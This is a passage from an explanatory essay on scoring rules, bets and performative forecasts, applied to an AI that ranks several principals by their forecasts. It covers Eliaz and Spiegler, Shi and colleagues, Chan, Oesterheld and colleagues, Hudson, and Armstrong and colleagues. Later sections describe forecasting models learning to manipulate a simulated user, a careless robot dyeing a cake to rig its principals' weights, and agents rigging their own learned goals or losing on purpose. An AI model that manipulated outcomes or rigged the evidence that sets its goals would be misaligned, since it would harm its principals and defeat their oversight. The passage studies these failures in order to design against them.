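Eliaz and Spiegler show that this holds generally. The two parties' combined expected gain is the difference between their beliefs multiplied by the stake, which is the difference between the payments for the two actions. They want the stake to be as large as possible, but it can't exceed the cost of taking the wrong action. Here that cost is 40, so the combined gain is 0.4 × 40 = 16. If Alice were the one betting on a small order, the limit would be her cost of ordering too little when demand is high. At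 the limit she still orders the right amount in both states, so the bet doesn't distort her business.

Alice and Bob still have to find out which of them is more optimistic, and each could misreport. Eliaz and Spiegler ask for a procedure with three properties:

- When both report honestly, they get the largest safe bet.
- Both are willing to take part, whatever they believe.
- Honesty is each one's best report on average over the beliefs the other might hold, provided the other is honest too.

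The last condition is weaker than strategyproofness. It assumes that both know how beliefs are distributed among people like them. The procedure may also use money, which Bahel and Sprumont rule out.

Such a procedure never exists if either of the two costs of cheating is zero. As the costs become more equal, it exists for more distributions of beliefs, and when they are equal, it exists for all of them.

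The reason becomes clearer if we think of the bet as a sale of shares in a ticket that pays 80 if Alice places a large order. With no bet, it is as if Alice and Bob each owned half of the ticket, because her half is the 40 she would lose by ordering too little when demand is high, and his is the 40 she would lose by ordering too much when it is low. The largest safe bet gives the whole ticket to whoever thinks high demand is more likely. Alice and Bob are then like two partners dividing up a business. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) shows that the business can always go to the partner who values it most, as long as neither starts with too large a share.

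If Alice could place a large order at no cost when demand was low, Bob could never safely let her bet that a large order would be placed, so the only possible bet would have Alice selling and Bob buying. She would then overstate the chance of high demand to get a better price, he would understate it, and they would sometimes fail to make a bet that both wanted. With equal shares, neither knows in advance who will be the buyer, so the reasons to overstate and understate balance out.

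If every belief from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the condition of Cramton and colleagues holds as long as neither party starts with more than about 79% of the ticket. The costs of ordering too little and ordering too much can therefore differ by a factor of up to about 3.7. If Alice's cost of ordering too little stayed at 40, the procedure would fail once her cost of ordering too much fell below about 11.

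With equal costs, Eliaz and Spiegler show that a sealed-bid auction is enough. The higher bidder pays their bid, the two parties split the revenue equally, and the winner receives 40 from the other if Alice places a large order. When every belief is equally likely, the best bid is 53.3 times one's probability of high demand. Alice bids 37.3 and Bob bids 16, so she wins and he keeps half of her bid, 18.7. By their own beliefs, she expects to gain 0.7 × 40 − 18.7 = 9.3 and he expects to gain 18.7 − 0.3 × 40 = 6.7.

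Alice would lose 40d² on average if she bid as if her belief were d higher or lower, the same kind of penalty as under the quadratic scoring rule. Someone who is 50% sure has the least to gain but still expects to gain 3.3, so everyone is willing to take part.

### When both parties can interfere

In the retailer's case only Alice can affect the outcome. Eliaz and Spiegler (2009), in *Bargaining over bets*, extended the model to two people who both act. In their main example, two colleagues work on a project that succeeds only if both make an effort. Their joint effort is worthwhile in one state of the world but not in the other. The colleagues disagree about how likely each state is, and they bet on whether the project gets finished.

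The danger comes from the pessimist, because either colleague can stop the project alone but neither can finish it alone. The stake therefore has to be no larger than what the pessimist would lose by shirking when the project is worth doing. Otherwise the pessimist shirks whether or not the project is worth doing, and collects the stake.

They also show how a simple betting scheme can fail. Each colleague guesses whether the project will be finished, and if exactly one of them is right, the other pays. A colleague who is 51% sure then guesses the same way as one who is certain. If one thinks success is 60% likely and the other thinks it is 90% likely, both guess success and no bet happens, even though they disagree enough to want one. Eliaz and Spiegler note that a bettor, unlike an ordinary buyer or seller, has no fixed direction in which to exaggerate. Alice's lies about the cake had no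 fixed direction either.

The earlier result still holds when the best safe bet doesn't change how anyone acts. Honest agreement then gets easier as the two parties' costs of interfering become more equal. In one application, two competing sellers bet on the market price without knowing whether their production costs will be high or low. Neither seller can raise the price alone, but when costs are high, either can lower it by selling at a loss. The size of that loss determines the stake. Because the two sellers are alike, honest agreement is possible for any distribution of beliefs.

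The limit on the stake disappears if the first two people bet on what a third person does. Neither bettor can change the outcome, so they can bet any amount and use part of their expected winnings to make sure the third person acts differently in the two states. The model doesn't let one bettor pay the third person in secret. A commenter on *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a proposal to score several forecasters against one another, raised this possibility. When everyone expects one candidate to win an election, a forecaster could bribe that candidate to drop out and forecast a win for the rival. The reply agreed that forecasters who can act on the world can make their own forecasts more accurate.

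The robot could limit the cake bet in the same way. Suppose that Alice or Bob would lose 5 units of utility by dyeing a cake. After seeing the colour, the robot could settle the bet with probability one-sixth and otherwise split the cake. Alice would then gain 30/6 = 5 from dyeing a green cake red, which only offsets her loss from dyeing it. The same is true for Bob if he dyes a red cake green. If Alice gives red a 90% chance and Bob gives it 10%, each expects 21.2, compared with 20 from always splitting and 27 from the full bet. If dyeing lost them no utility, the robot would have to always split the cake to remove the incentive to dye it.

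### Rewarding forecasts without rewarding damage

A forecaster can sometimes profit from an outcome that is bad for everyone else. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) gives the example of a company that runs an internal prediction market on whether a product will be released successfully. An employee could make money by betting against the release and then sabotaging it.

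A forecaster with no stake in an event can still be tempted to change its outcome. Under the quadratic score, someone who honestly reports a probability p expects 1 − p(1 − p). If they can force the outcome, they can report certainty and score 1, a gain of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 90% and 0.25 at 50%. They get the full gain only if they make the outcome certain. The gain is the same whichever outcome they force, so an employee who thinks the release has a 50% chance would gain as much by wrecking it as by rescuing it.

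Shi and colleagues characterise the proper scoring rules that never reward such damage, which they call "principal-aligned". Here "principal" means the person who runs the market and pays the forecasters, not someone an AI serves. For a yes-or-no event, the condition is that an honest forecaster's expected score never falls as the good outcome becomes more likely. The quadratic score fails this condition when the good outcome's probability, p, is below 50%, because the expected score then rises as p falls. Paying the forecaster an extra 1 if the good outcome happens fixes this, because the expected payment becomes 1 + p². The forecaster still does best to report honestly, since the bonus doesn't depend on the report.

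Removing the incentive to sabotage is expensive when there are many forecasters. A market can pay each trader only for improving on the previous forecast. With the quadratic score and a starting forecast of 50%, this costs the organiser at most 0.25, however many people trade. But a trader who finds the forecast at 90% and can sabotage the product will make 0.81 by moving the forecast to zero. A bonus of 2 per trader for a successful release is enough to remove this incentive in every case, but with ten traders it costs 20. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any rule that never rewards harmful actions costs the organiser about n times as much as one that sometimes does, where n is the number of forecasters. They find a similar result when the forecasters can take only some actions, or when the organiser's interests are uncertain.

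This repair doesn't work when the reward is priority weight. If every principal gets a bonus when the good outcome happens, all the weights rise together and the shares stay the same. Shares add up to 100%, so if Alice's share is larger after a red cake than after a green one, Bob's must be larger after a green one. Any formula that shifts weight based on the outcome gives one of them a reason to want red and the other a reason to want green, so the AI has to deter interference in some other way or stop shifting weight.

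*Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) points out that the organiser in this setting only observes what happens and pays out. The AI also decides what to do, and the principals care about its decisions.

### Forecasters with something to gain elsewhere

In other models the forecaster can't affect the event but has a stake in the decision that the forecast informs. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2011) studied a market in which one trader has such a stake. They found that if everyone knows for certain about the stake, the market can in many cases still reveal everything the traders know, but the trader with the stake has to make a costly move to earn the others' trust.

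Suppose Alice knows something that makes a hurricane either 40% or 60% likely, and the market pays her 100 times her quadratic score. She also earns 1 for every percentage point by which the other traders' estimate rises. If the true figure is 40% and she persuades them that it is 60%, she gains 20. Reporting 60% instead of 40% costs her only 4 in expected payment, so nobody believes a report of 60%. Reporting 85% when she believes 40% costs her just over 20, which is more than she would gain. If she believes 60%, reporting 85% costs her only 6.25, so she does it to be believed. The others know this and take a report of 85% to mean 60%. Everyone ends up with the right estimate, but Alice loses 6.25 by misreporting her belief.

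This fails when the others aren't sure whether Alice has an interest. If she has nothing to gain and believes 60%, she reports 60%. If she has an interest and believes 40%, she can make the same report at a loss of 4, and the others can't tell the two cases apart. Chen and colleagues found that when it is uncertain whether the outside interest exists, and the interest is large enough, the traders can't establish trust and the market no longer reveals all their information.

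*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion about what the organiser needs to know. It proposes paying experts an amount that, added to what they gain from the decision, forms a proper scoring rule. If the city in the earlier flood example knows what the expert earns from its spending, it can deduct that amount from her fee, so that she does best by reporting honestly. Without knowing her interest, the city can't in general ensure an honest report.

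In the cake example, a compensation payment would defeat its own purpose, because the robot could make Alice indifferent to the colour only by taking back whatever the bet gave her.

### Limiting what an event can do to a weight

These models suggest two practical limits for an AI that ranks its principals by their forecasts. The first is a cap on how much any one event can change a principal's weight.

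A crude cap on the belief-weighted rule creates a new reason to lie. Suppose no event can change the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by more than a factor of 1.5. Alice believes the cake is 90% likely to be red, and Bob reports 10%. If Alice reports honestly, the ratio rises by a factor of 1.5 if the cake is red and falls by the same factor if it is green. If she reports 15%, the ratio still rises by a factor of 1.5 on red but falls by only about 6% on green.

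Freeman and colleagues' rule avoids this, within the limits already described, because its cap is part of a proper score. If it puts 10% of each share at stake, Alice needs at least seven events to get from half the weight to the two-thirds that wins her a whole cake, even if she forecasts each one perfectly and Bob is as wrong as possible. With her whole share at stake, one such event takes her to 75%. Steering seven events is usually harder than steering one. But the cap doesn't stop a principal just below a threshold from crossing it, and it slows down an honest principal with better forecasts as much as a dishonest one. It also makes the AI miss bets that both principals want.

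Eliaz and Spiegler's limit is better targeted, because it ties the stake on each event to how hard that event is to change. The AI could let earthquake forecasts move the weights a lot and forecasts of a cake's colour hardly at all. But it would have to know how hard interference is for each principal, and a principal who wanted larger stakes would overstate the difficulty. It would also have to know how much each principal values extra weight. Because weight lasts, that value grows with the number of decisions still to come. After dyeing one cake, Alice gets the whole of each later cake that she and Bob agree about, which is worth 10 more to her than half. A cap that made the dye unprofitable for a single cake would be much too loose for a hundred.

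The second limit is to leave events that a principal controls out of the weight updates. This is the strictest form of the cap, since an event that someone can change without effort or expense should carry no stake. The robot would then split every cake, like the robot that refuses to bet. The AI would also have to leave out everything that follows from an excluded event. If the robot ignored the cake's colour but updated the weights on the crumbs' colour, Alice's dye would work just as well.

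Control is usually a matter of degree. A government can influence next year's inflation rate but can't set it. Two governments sharing an AI would argue about which events each controlled, and each would want to exclude from the weighting the events that the other forecasts well.

Excluding events that principals can control also rules out some of the most useful bets. Eliaz and Spiegler mention a business partner who is optimistic about the firm and takes a lower salary in return for more stock options, while a pessimistic partner would prefer a higher salary and fewer options. The partner can affect the firm's profits, and sometimes hurts them by taking too many risks. But the options also give the partner a reason to work hard, and an AI that ignored every event its principals could control would never reward anyone for making a favorable forecast come true.

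## Forecasts that change what the AI does, and so come true

Alice doesn't need food dye if her forecast can change the event by itself. People who hear that petrol will run short fill their tanks, and the petrol runs short. An AI that is told a café will fail doesn't open it, so nobody finds out whether it would have failed. A self-fulfilling forecast helps bring about the event it predicts, but some forecasts help prevent the event they predict. Researchers call any forecast that changes outcomes "performative".

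### A shortage that the forecast helps to cause

Suppose the AI that Alice shares with Bob publishes her forecast of a petrol shortage in their town. If she announces 60%, the chance of a shortage is 60%. Each percentage point she adds or subtracts moves the chance half a point in the same direction, because drivers worry more when the forecast is higher. Alice knows this and wants to maximize her expected quadratic score.

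| Alice's report | Chance of a shortage once she announces it | Her expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 0.74 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.76 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.78 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.80 |

Only the 60% report is still correct after allowing for its own effect on events. The literature calls such a forecast a "fixed point". But Alice earns more by announcing that a shortage is certain, although the chance is then only 80%.

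An honest forecaster's expected score, 1 − p(1 − p), rises as the chance p gets closer to 0 or 1, and Alice can push p in that direction. If she reports 60% plus a small amount d, she loses 0.25d² for inaccuracy but gains 0.1d + 0.25d² because the event is now easier to predict. As in the flood-barrier example, a small lie raises her expected score. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, her best report is about 82%, which makes the chance 71%.

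Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, proved that this problem affects every proper scoring rule that treats the two outcomes alike. If forecasts move the chance of an event toward the forecast value, as in the petrol example, the honest report is never the best one unless the chance is exactly 0%, 50% or 100%.

Chan also modelled forecasts that push events the other way. If a forecast makes an election look nearly certain, the favourite's supporters may stay at home. In this model, the closer a forecast is to 0% or 100%, the more it pulls the real chance toward 50%. Suppose a candidate would have an 80% chance without a published forecast. If Alice announces 80%, the chance drops to about 69%. A forecast of 73% would be accurate, but her best report under the quadratic score is 68%, which leaves the candidate with a 76% chance. She understates because a bolder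 forecast would make the race harder to call. Chan counts only 80% as honest, since that was the chance before any forecast, though 73% would be more useful to a voter who reads it.

### Fining people who misreport

Chan proposes audits as a remedy. For example, if a bank has misreported an important economic figure, investigators can subpoena its documents. In the model, the forecaster is more likely to fail an audit the further the report is from the honest one, so the expected fine grows with the square of the gap.

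If Alice's expected fine in the petrol example equals the square of the gap, her best report falls from 100% to 65%. With a fine ten times as large, it falls to 60.5%. No finite multiple of this fine brings it to 60%, because a small enough lie still gains her more than it adds to her expected fine.

Chan therefore suggests keeping the audits but paying forecasters a fixed fee, regardless of their report or the outcome. The report then affects a forecaster's earnings only through the fine, so honesty is best. Chan acknowledges that an auditor must already know a lot about the real chance to tell how far a report is from it, and that it isn't clear how to fine an algorithm.

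For an AI with several principals, the equivalent of the fixed fee is a priority weight that doesn't respond to forecasts, with a deduction for principals whom auditors catch lying. The AI would then be back to Harsanyi's fixed weights and could no longer settle bets between people who disagree.

### How close a scoring rule can come

Chan's theorem doesn't cover scoring rules that treat the two outcomes differently. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues asked how accurate a well-chosen rule could make forecasts when the forecaster knows how the report will change events but the person who sets the rule doesn't.

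In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The formula assumed for the readers' reaction makes three forecasts accurate once announced: 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the quadratic score, 10% and 90% both earn 0.91, and 60% earns 0.76. But the AI scores highest by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the real chance about 95% and earns 0.946.

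The report with the highest expected score can also be far from the only accurate one. Suppose 80% is the only accurate forecast, and below 80% the real chance falls by 0.97 points for every point the forecaster takes off the report. A forecaster who announces 80% expects a score of 0.84. Announcing 0% lowers the event's real chance to 2.4% and raises the expected score to 0.976.

For an event with two outcomes, the error in the best report follows a simple formula, as long as that report is not 0% or 100%. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the chance is p. Then

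report − real chance = influence × G′(report) / G″(report)

Influence is how many points the real chance moves when the report moves by one point. G′, the slope of G, is the forecaster's gain from making the event likelier. G″, the slope's rate of change, determines how heavily the rule penalizes a small misreport. For the quadratic score, G′/G″ is (2p − 1)/2, so an influence of one half can lead to errors of up to 25 points. For the logarithmic score, the largest error with that influence is about 11 points, as in the petrol example.

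To keep the error small, the designer needs a rule that always makes the punishment large compared with the temptation, such as an exponential rule. If the forecaster reports q, the score is e^(Kq) × (1 + K(1 − q)) if the event happens and e^(Kq) × (1 − Kq) if it doesn't. G(p) is e^(Kp), and the ratio of slope to curvature is 1/K everywhere. With an influence of one half and K = 50, the error is never more than one percentage point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any limit on the forecaster's influence, a designer can make the error as small as they like in this way. If the influence is always below one, there is only one accurate forecast, and the designer can also bring the best report as close to it as they like.

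The drawback is that the penalty for a small error varies enormously. With K = 50, it is about 24 million times as large when the chance is 67% as when it is 33%. Oesterheld and colleagues note that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another, and that a model trained on such a rule might learn to forecast well only where the stakes are high. They prove that every scoring rule with this kind of guarantee has the same defect.

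The exponential rule also gives the forecaster a constant incentive to make the event more likely. In the bank example, the newspaper's AI would choose something close to the 90% forecast over the other two accurate ones, and so help to cause a run. If the designer instead applied the rule to the chance that no run happens, the AI would favour the 10% forecast. That version meets Shi and colleagues' condition for never rewarding damage, but the designer has to know which outcome is good.

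### Why three outcomes are harder

When an event has more than two outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes. With two outcomes, Alice can lie only by moving one number up or down, and the exponential rule matches the penalty for moving it to what she could gain. A third outcome lets her misreport the chances of two outcomes and profit from a change in the chance of the other. Suppose she forecasts a football match, and shifting some of her probability from a draw to an away win motivates the home team. She then profits because a home win has become more certain.

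To prove that some lie of this kind can always raise the forecaster's score, Oesterheld and colleagues picture all possible forecasts as a triangle, where each corner is a forecast that one outcome is certain. Forecasts that would earn an honest forecaster the same score lie on a curve. One of these curves passes around a circle in the middle of the triangle, and a short stretch of it can bend only slightly. Reporting the forecast at one end of the stretch when the forecast at the other end is true therefore lowers the score very little. If moving the report along the stretch makes the event more predictable, the forecaster gains by doing it.

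The theorem leaves room for rules that are accurate enough to use. The error a designer must accept grows at least in proportion to the forecaster's influence, but when that influence is small, the minimum error in the proof is only about 1.3% of it.

Ordinary scoring rules do much worse than that minimum. Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with five outcomes, in which the real probabilities depended linearly on the report. They calculated the best report under the quadratic score in 948 of them; the others took too long to solve. The distance between the report and the real probabilities averaged 0.10, with a median of 0.076. For example, a report that is 7 percentage points too high for one outcome and 7 too low for another is at a distance of about 0.1. They conclude that errors of more than 5–10% are common. The simulated forecaster knows exactly how each report would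 change events, so these figures measure the incentive to misreport, not how people behave.

The problem disappears if forecasters take the current chance as given and try to match it. Suppose Alice announces a 100% chance of a shortage and sees that the real chance is 80%. She announces 80% the next time and sees 70%, then announces 70% and sees 65%, and so on until she reaches 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several standard ways of training a model work like this. A market also ends up close to an accurate forecast if each trader is too small to move the price much. If the AI published an average of its principals' forecasts, weighted by their shares, a principal with 1% of the weight would be too small to move the average much, but two principals with half the weight each would not.

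### Asking what would follow from each action

Forecasts often change events only by changing what somebody decides to do. For such cases, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes asking for a separate forecast for each possible decision. Suppose many Covid cases are certain without social distancing and impossible with it, and the government will order distancing if and only if the forecast chance of many cases is above one half. No single forecast can be right, because a high one leads to few cases and a low one leads to many. But the pair of forecasts "100% without distancing, 0% with it" is right whatever the government does.

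This works under an assumption that Boeken and colleagues call forecast-invariance, which means that once we know which action somebody took, the forecast gives no further information about the outcome. The assumption holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and no hidden factor influences both. They prove that if a designer knows only what can cause what, this is the only case in which a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist.

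The actions must also be specific enough. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the example of a professor who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but not for each dish. By predicting that the professor won't enjoy the meal, a forecaster could get them to order something cheap. Hudson proposes listing actions in great detail and searching the list by repeatedly halving it, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand options.

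The belief-weighted rule already requires forecasts of this kind, because the "do" in its formula takes the AI's actions as given. In the petrol example, the AI would have to treat publishing as one of its actions and ask for the chance of a shortage after each announcement it could make. It could also keep the forecasts secret from the town, but the theorem behind the rule assumes that Bob, who buys petrol too, knows what Alice believes.

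### The café that never opens

Asking about each action creates another problem because the AI takes only one of them. Suppose it will open a café at either the north or the south site. Alice knows a café would have a 50% chance of making a profit in the north and a 25% chance in the south, and the AI opens it wherever her forecast is higher.

If she honestly gives the north a 50% chance, the AI chooses the north, and she expects a quadratic score of 0.75. If she says that the north has a 20% chance, the AI chooses the south, and her honest forecast of 25% there has an expected score of 0.81, because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance. She is never scored on the false 20%, because no café opens in the north. Othman and Sandholm devised this example in 2010, and Hudson gives their numbers for the logarithmic score, which are −0.56 for the lie and −0.69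 for honesty.

Alice has no preference between the two sites here. A principal who disliked the north site would have even more reason to talk it down, much as Alice exaggerated the risk of a burglary at her shop.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule solves this if it treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. Boeken and colleagues add that if forecasts can affect the choice of action at all, ordinary scoring rules can even reward a false forecast about the action taken. For example, if a correct forecast always led to the action whose outcome is hard to predict, a forecaster might have to lie about every action to steer the choice away from it.

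Chen, Kash and colleagues showed in 2011 that the decision-maker can solve the problem by choosing partly at random. The forecaster's expected score, in the form that *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) gives, adds up the following product over every action and outcome:

chance of taking the action, given the report × chance of the outcome, given the action × score

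If the decision-maker divides each score by the chance of taking that action, the chance cancels out, leaving the sum of the forecaster's expected scores for all the actions, as if somebody had tested every one. When the AI opens at the better-looking site 90% of the time and at the other site 10% of the time, Alice expects a score of 1.56 if she is honest and 1.47 if she reports 20% for the north.

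The random choice lowers the café's chance of making a profit from 50% to 47.5%. Every action, even a terrible one, must have some chance of happening, and Hudson doubts that people would commit to that. Decision-makers also may not know exactly how likely they were to take each action. Very small probabilities make the tests very rare and their scores very large.

Another method is to pay the forecaster in proportion to how good the outcome is. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2020 that this leads to the best action. If Alice gets 1 for a profitable café, she expects 0.5 from being honest and 0.25 from steering the AI south. But she would also expect 0.5 if she forecast 90% for the north, so this payment doesn't ensure that her forecasts are accurate.

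Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding a proper score that is too small to change which site she prefers. If she also gets 0.2 times her quadratic score, she expects 0.65 from reporting honestly, 0.62 from reporting 90% for the north and 0.41 from steering the AI south. For this to work, the designer has to know what the outcomes are worth and the smallest possible difference in value between two actions.

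They also propose to stop rewarding predictability. The p(1 − p) in the expected quadratic score is the event's own uncertainty, and it is why Alice prefers easy questions. If a chain opens several cafés on the strength of one forecast, it can estimate that part from the results and take it out. For a forecast of q and n cafés, of which a fraction f make a profit, the remaining loss is

(f − q)² − f(1 − f)/(n − 1)

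Even with only two cafés, this equals (q − p)² on average, where p is the real chance. An honest forecast then has an expected loss of zero for either site, so Alice gains nothing by steering the chain south, although she still loses nothing by lying about a site it never tries. The method also works for the petrol shortage if the AI can collect results from many similar towns. The expected loss would be zero for announcing 60% and 0.04 for announcing 100%.

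### Scoring forecasters against each other

In Hudson's solution, at least two forecasters report on every action, and each one's score is their own proper score minus the average of the others'. These scores always add up to zero. If the AI moves to an action that is easier to predict, everyone's proper score rises and nobody gains an advantage over the others. The solution needs neither random choices nor a measure of how good each outcome is.

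Hudson then has the decision-maker take the most favourable forecast for each action and choose the action that looks best. In the café example, suppose Alice and Bob both falsely say that the north has a 20% chance. The AI opens in the south and they tie. But if Alice reported 50% for the north, the AI would open there and she would beat Bob by 0.3² = 0.09. If Bob falsely gives the south a 90% chance, the AI opens there, and Alice's honest report of 25% beats his by 0.65² = 0.42. A forecaster can therefore always gain by correcting a lie that would lead to the wrong site.

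Hudson proves that whenever no forecaster can gain by changing their own report, the AI takes the best action and everyone's forecast for that action is honest. Among rules that treat all outcomes, actions and forecasters alike, only those whose scores add up to a fixed total can achieve this.

To test the idea, Hudson trained small models to forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions, in a way that let them learn to influence a simulated user's choice. With ordinary scores, the models became more accurate about the action the user chose but much less accurate overall, and the user's results stopped improving early. With competitive scores, accuracy and the user's results both kept rising. Competition also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. When the two competing forecasts differed, it reduced manipulation faster than training in which forecasts had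 no influence. But both forecasts came from the same model, with different parts switched off at random, so the experiment gives little evidence about competitors that really disagree.

The theorems assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, but principals who disagree can't all know them. Suppose Alice and Bob both think a café in the north has a 50% chance of succeeding. For the south, Alice thinks 45% and Bob thinks 25%. If both are honest, the AI opens the café in the north and they tie. If Alice claims 51% for the south, the AI opens it there instead, and by her own beliefs she expects to beat Bob by 0.036. So competition removes her incentive to steer the AI toward easy questions, but gives her an incentive to steer it toward questions she thinks Bob gets wrong.

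### What an AI can use for its priority weights

Priority weights already have much of Hudson's structure. When two principals use the weighted-score mechanism, Alice's share changes by her share times Bob's share times the difference between their scores. Under the belief-weighted rule, the logarithm of the ratio of their weights changes by the difference between their logarithmic scores. In the petrol example, suppose Bob reports 60%, Alice reports 100%, and the AI publishes the average. The chance of a shortage is then 70%, so Alice's expected score is 0.70 and Bob's is 0.78. Alice therefore has no reason to exaggerate if they agree about the facts and want only weight.

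Rewarding forecasters for results is harder here, because a bonus for everyone leaves their shares of the weight unchanged. The AI would also need to know how much the café was worth to each forecaster, and they could misreport that.

The larger difficulty is that principals care what the AI does. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* points out that earlier work on decisions assumed that experts cared only about their payment. Hudson's theorem has the same limit. If Alice badly wants the café in the south, she can claim a 51% chance there and accept the expected loss of weight.

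Random testing at least lets the AI check claims that it would otherwise never test. Suppose that on 90% of nights the security robot guards the shop it thinks is at greater risk, and on the remaining 10% it guards the other shop. If Alice and Bob are honest, this raises the expected loss from burglaries by 0.5 a night. The robot divides each score by the chance of leaving that shop unguarded, so a score can be up to ten times its usual size. To keep anyone's share from becoming negative, the robot can put only a tenth of each share at stake.

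Alice thinks her shop has a 10% chance of being burgled if the robot leaves it unguarded. If she claims a little over 15%, the robot guards her shop on 90% of nights instead of 10%. She would lose 100 units in a burglary, so the lie saves her an expected 8 units a night. With equal weights, it lowers her expected share of the weight by about 0.006 percentage points, so she would be honest only if having all the weight were worth more than 128,000 units to her. If the robot instead guarded each shop on half of the nights, Alice would gain nothing from lying, but the robot would be ignoring everyone's forecasts.

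## When the AI can influence the evidence that ranks its principals

Like Alice and Bob, the robot could dye the cake. Since the cake's colour determines whose wishes count for more, the robot could then decide this for itself. Whether it has any reason to do so depends on how its designers write the rule.

### A robot with a pot of dye

Suppose Alice thinks the cake is 90% likely to be red, Bob thinks it is 40% likely, and they start with equal weights. Before it looks in the box, the robot can leave the cake alone, dye it red or dye it green. Alice and Bob agree that the dye always works.

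If the robot leaves the cake alone and finds it red, Alice's weight becomes 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.20. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5 and splitting it scores 13, so she gets all of it. If the cake is green, the weights are 0.05 and 0.30, and Bob gets all of it, which scores 9. These scores already account for the probability of each colour, so leaving the cake alone scores 13.5 + 9 = 22.5 in total.

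If the robot dyes the cake, the colour is no longer evidence about anything. Alice and Bob both gave a 100% probability to a red cake after red dye, and the robot uses that probability because of the "do" in the formula. The weights stay equal, so the robot splits the cake and the plan scores 20. The robot therefore does not dye the cake.

Now suppose a programmer forgets that the robot can affect the cake's colour. The program treats every green cake as if it had come out of the oven green, and it rescales the weights after each update so that they sum to 1. After a green cake, Bob has 86% of the weight, and giving him the cake scores 0.857 × 30 = 25.7. After a red cake, Alice has 69% of the weight.

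| What the robot does | Score under the correct rule | Score under the careless version | Who gets the cake under the careless version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the cake alone | 22.5 | 22.5 | Alice if red, Bob if green |
| Dyes it red | 20 | 20.8 | Alice |
| Dyes it green | 20 | 25.7 | Bob |

The careless robot dyes the cake green and gives it to Bob. Alice gets nothing and Bob gets 30, whereas they would have expected 27 and 18 respectively from a robot that left the cake alone. With equal weights, the plan is worth 15, but the robot scores it at 25.7.

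The robot prefers green because green would concentrate the weight more than red would, not because it favours Bob. Its score is highest when one principal holds nearly all the weight, because satisfying that person is then almost enough. Bob gave green six times the probability that Alice did, while Alice gave red only 2.25 times the probability that Bob did. The robot therefore brings about green, although the principals' average forecast for it was only 35%.

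The correct rule avoids this because the weights behave like beliefs. Critch's fictional coin determines whose picture of the world is true, and Alice's weight share is the robot's probability that the coin landed on her side. Using the average forecast, the robot expects a 65% chance of a red cake, which would raise her share to 69.2%, and a 35% chance of a green one, which would lower it to 14.3%, so her expected share is still 50%. If the robot dyes the cake green, her share also stays at 50%. People who expect to be more convinced tomorrow should already be more convinced today, and for the same reason, the robot can't expect any action to push the weights in a chosen direction. Under the careless version, however, dyeing the cake green is certain to cut Alice's share from 50% to 14%.

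The average holds only under the robot's combined beliefs. Under their own beliefs, Alice and Bob each expect to end up with about 64% of the weight.

### Learning processes that an agent can rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies a general version of this problem, in which an agent learns what its goal should be while already pursuing that goal. The paper defines two conditions that a good learning process should meet.

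A process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the environment, so the agent's actions can reveal the goal but can't change it. It is unriggable if the goal the agent ends up with, averaged over everything that might happen, is the same whatever the agent does. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

The paper's example is a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts the answer. Becoming a banker is worth 10 to a child who has learned to want that, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 to a child who has learned to want that. If the parents are sure to agree, but the child doesn't know on which career, asking either parent reveals the same fact, so the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent's answer is like a separate coin toss, the chance of "banker" is 50% whoever the child asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because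 the parents may disagree, and then the choice of parent determines the career. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask.

Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss rules for serving several principals. The careless version is riggable, but the belief-weighted rule meets their stricter condition. If we treat the coin as part of the environment, it has fixed whose utility counts before the robot acts.

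An agent with a riggable process may choose something worse for every goal it might have. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the value of either career by 1. The child still asks her, because 9 as a banker is better than 1 as a doctor. The careless robot has the same fault. If the dye tastes so bad that it lowers both Alice's and Bob's utility by 1, dyeing the cake green still scores 24.7, more than the 22.5 from leaving it alone. Alice and Bob would both have been better off if the robot had given Bob an undyed cake. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does this, and that for every riggable process there is some way of relabelling the goals that would make the agent do it.

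An agent can still gain by influencing an unriggable process, as their chess example shows. A coin decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can change this so that it earns 1 if the other side wins. The chance that it ends up rewarded if white wins is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the switch, since losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

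They also trained simple agents on a 12-square grid containing the two parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope. The money was worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each step carried a penalty of 0.1. They ran the training 1,000 times for each set-up.

| What the parents will say | What the riggable or influenceable agent did | Its real result | Result of an uninfluenceable agent |
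|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walked to the mother and back before taking the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asked nobody and took the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asked the father, who was nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

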